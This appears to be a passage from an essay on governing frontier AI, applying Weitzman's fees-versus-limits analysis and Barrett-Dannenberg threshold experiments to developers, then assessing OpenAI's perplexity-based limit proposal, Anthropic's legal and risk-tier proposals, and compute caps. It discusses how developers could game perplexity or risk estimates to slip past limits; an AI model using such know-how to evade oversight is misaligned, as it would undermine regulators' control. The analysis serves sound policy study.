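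Uncertainty about where danger begins therefore weakens Weitzman's argument for fixed limits, because it changes the slope of the harm. In his model, ordinary uncertainty about how bad pollution is leaves that slope unchanged and makes both instruments worse by the same amount.

But comparing the two slopes leaves out two problems with a fee near a catastrophe. A company can't pay for a disaster that destroys it, so the regulator would have to collect the fee in advance, based on an estimate of the risk. The benefit and the danger are also likely to be correlated. A breakthrough that makes the next doubling unexpectedly valuable may also make the model more dangerous, and under a fee the company would then go furthest when it should be most careful. Such a correlation, which Weitzman's paper allows for, favours limits.

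A fee also shares a weakness of the cost-benefit rule for stopping, since a company willing to pay it at 128 hours may be willing to pay it at every higher level of capability. Roberts and Spence (1976) showed that combining a limit with a fee can work better than either alone when the regulator is unsure of firms' costs. For AI, that suggests safeguards that tighten with capability, below a limit that no company may cross.

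### Groups facing an unknown threshold

Weitzman's regulator can enforce its decision, but AI developers may have to restrain themselves. Laboratory experiments suggest that self-restraint is much harder when nobody knows where the threshold is.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) had groups of ten people play a game for money. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a catastrophe, ten at a cost of €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

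In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. If everyone else gives 15, a player who also gives 15 pays €6 and saves €15, so holding back makes no sense. In another version the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely, and the players had to decide before they knew. Once the group has reached 100 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point:

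```
value of one more chip to the giver:  €0.05 + 1% × €15  = €0.20
value to all ten players together:    €0.50 + 1% × €150 = €2.00
cost of an expensive chip:                                €1.00
```

The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, but no individual gains by giving an expensive one.

Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe, even when the size of the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Those groups still tended to propose ambitious targets, but the players pledged less than they proposed and gave less than they pledged.

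In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg kept the centre of the range at 150 and varied its width. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost always failed when it was wider. The payoffs explain the difference. If the group has contributed enough to be completely safe, a player who takes back one expensive chip gains €0.95 and increases the expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range. Taking it back pays if the range is wider than about 16 chips, or 8 on either side of 150. Reducing the uncertainty from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not remove the incentive to take a chip back.

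### From ten players to a few AI developers

AI developers face the same temptation. A self-interested developer will continue if another doubling is worth more to it than the expected loss that doubling adds. Per doubling, this added loss is at most p × 0.4 / σ of what the developer stands to lose, where p is the conditional risk and σ is the uncertainty in doublings. With a conditional risk of 10%, the maximum is 8% if the uncertainty is half a doubling and 1.3% if it is 3 doublings. A developer that values another doubling at 3% of what it stands to lose would stop at about 79 hours in the first case and would never stop in the second. Three doublings is the minimum uncertainty suggested earlier for planning, so AI developers appear to face too much uncertainty for self-interest to make them stop.

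The experiment's numbers don't apply directly to AI development. Its players made one decision about small sums, while a handful of AI companies deal with each other for years, watch each other closely and can respond if one breaks an agreement. That should make cooperation easier. But the players knew the range and its probabilities, and AI developers disagree about both. Most people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe also have no part in the companies' decisions.

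Contributions in the game add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. With AI, one developer past the danger threshold may be enough to cause disaster, however careful the others are. This makes an agreement more fragile, but it also means that a company far behind the leader adds less risk by catching up, at least if both are equally careful.

A red line could give developers a known point with a known loss beyond it, which the players with an uncertain threshold lacked, but the loss has to be real. In the game with a range of 100 to 200, the organizers could have fined any player who gave fewer than 20 chips. If the other nine gave all of theirs, a player would save at most €8 by holding back, so a fine of €9 would have been enough to keep everyone at 20. Without a fine, a written target is much like the players' pledges, which did not hold. The experiments therefore support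 enforceable limits more than voluntary ones.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that the company has long used it to track pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual form of the measure is

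```
log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability that the model gave
                 to the token that actually came next)
```

Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal codebase. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that the model typically gives the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

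| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | below 0.8 | at least 45% |
| Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.70–0.68 | 50–51% |

Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and he says nobody could have predicted that the earlier ones would appear at these scores. In our terms, OpenAI can place its models on his scale, but where the danger threshold lies on it is unknown. The window is an extrapolation from recent progress, not an estimate of where a catastrophe becomes possible.

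He wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. This combines the two kinds of rule, since each limit stays fixed until the safeguards reach the milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

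OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews, they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and they would let the limits rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Diario TI reports that the essay leaves open where the first limit lies, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Judging by the experiments, the lack of stated consequences for breaking the limit is the most serious omission.

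### Comparing scores between companies

The earliest objection concerned tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so a direct comparison would make Anthropic look closer to any limit.

Suppose two equally good models read the same text, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 1,040 for each. The first divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the second into 1,600:

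```
first model:    1,040 / 1,300 = 0.80
second model:   1,040 / 1,600 = 0.65
```

With a limit of 0.70, the second model would breach it and the first would be well within it. Dividing both totals by the same number fixes this. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* does so by converting one model's score to the other's token count, which here gives 0.80 for both. OpenAI employees quickly replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment was not difficult and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

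The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. Outsiders can't check scores on OpenAI's private code, and a company that trains on different material may do worse on it without being less capable. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible when companies cooperate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that OpenAI let Microsoft test its MAI-2 Base model on the same text. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft happens to use OpenAI's tokenizer, but for other companies Suleyman suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead of per token, and using new test sets.

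Equal steps in perplexity may also represent unequal steps in ability. Text is never fully predictable, so the score has a floor at some unknown point above zero. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window, is a slightly smaller step than going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But if the floor is at 0.5, the step to GPT-4 removed 16% of the removable error, and the step to 0.69 would remove 27%. If the floor is at 0.6, the figures are 21% and 44%. A buffer of a fixed size on this scale could therefore protect less as models approach the floor.

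### Progress that perplexity misses

Perplexity measures a model before the later stages of training. OpenAI lists this as one of its weaknesses, because reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi notes that the perplexity scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later, after reasoning models had arrived. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have left most of the progress between the two models unrestricted.

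Even in pretraining, a better score doesn't always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model answers nine out of ten yes-or-no questions correctly, with 99.9% confidence each time, and another answers eight correctly, with 80% confidence each time. The first is more accurate but has a worse log-perplexity (0.69 against 0.50), almost entirely because of its one confident mistake.

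Developers now try to minimize perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to keep the measured score high. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it is surely easy to raise perplexity with little effect on the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could do this deliberately on a given test set, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

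On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called pretraining loss, the same measure under another name, an excellent research tool that helps forecast a model's strength. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, which a complete system would have to make up for.

These limitations suggest using perplexity as one trigger among several. A very low score is good evidence that a model may have new abilities, but a higher score can't show that the model is safe, because later training may have added the abilities that matter. Other evaluations have to test for those. Both Pachocki and the November essay propose combining perplexity with other measurements.

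### Limits set by law, and limits on speed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rival proposal on the same day as OpenAI's essay. He would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he gives no values for these thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. Both proposals let capability rise with safeguards, but Amodei's would be enforced by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents his proposal as an early outline for legislation.

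Someone would still have to decide whether safety had improved enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls about this, given the current state of risk assessment. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This limit is also fixed, but inspectors can measure computing power without anyone having to know what a model can do.

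A cap on research also prevents a problem with limiting only finished models. Stein-Perlman warns that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited. Suppose a limit holds models at 32 hours for a year while research continues at its old pace of one doubling every four months. When the limit ends, a company could go straight to 256 hours, and the expected risk of a single release would rise from 1.6% to 6.9%. The pause would have given people a year to work on safeguards, but no experience with the models in between. However, a cap on computing power also slows harmless research, and better methods can still raise capability within it.

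Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Lifland welcomes this but expects a modest effect. In his modelling, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the waiting period applies to every small improvement in a model. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continued in the meantime.

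### Limits on risk instead of capability

Anthropic's earlier policies grouped models into safety levels, each of which paired a set of capabilities with the safeguards they required. The 2026 policy puts more weight on Risk Reports, in which the company argues for an overall rating of the danger. That rating can reflect anything that affects expected risk, such as a model's propensities and how well the monitoring works. A capable model with strong safeguards can therefore be rated safer than a weaker one without them, which isn't possible under a limit based only on capability.

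The drawback is that outsiders have less to check. Readers cannot tell from a rating of "low" how probable a catastrophe is or what rating would make the company stop. If Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the company could call both figures low without contradicting itself.

A numerical limit would solve this. Koessler and colleagues suggest defining such limits by the likelihood and severity of harm. One way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 10% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of a million then count equally, at 1,000 expected deaths each. Many people would consider the second worse, because society might not recover from it. Dutch guidelines for hazardous installations also give extra weight to larger accidents, requiring the probability to be a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths. They tolerate an accident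 that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, but one that kills a hundred or more only once in ten million years.

Limits on risk could also come in tiers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to lay the groundwork for a common standard. *Risk Tiers* (2025) describes the results and concludes that a complete standard would need more work. Suppose, for illustration, that one tier covers expected risks below 0.1%, a second those from 0.1% to 1%, and a third those above 1%, with stricter duties in each higher tier. Without extra safeguards, the 32-hour model in the worked example has an expected risk of 1.6%, which puts it in the highest tier. Safeguards that halve the conditional risk would move it to the middle tier.

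Tiers still have sharp lines, but crossing one changes what the law requires a company to do about a given risk, and safeguards can move a model back across it. Rough estimates are also good enough if each tier covers a factor of ten in risk. For example, raising the uncertainty from 2 doublings to 3 raises the model's expected risk from 1.6% to 2.5%, which leaves it in the same tier.

A company can still lower its model's expected risk by changing its best guess about where danger begins. If it argues for 512 hours instead of 128, the expected risk falls to 0.23%, and the model drops a tier without any new safeguards. Informed forecasters disagree by well over the two doublings this takes. Under a capability limit, a company that wants to continue has to show that its model scores below the line, but under a risk limit it only has to defend a higher guess about where danger begins. Someone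 other than the company would therefore have to make or approve that guess.
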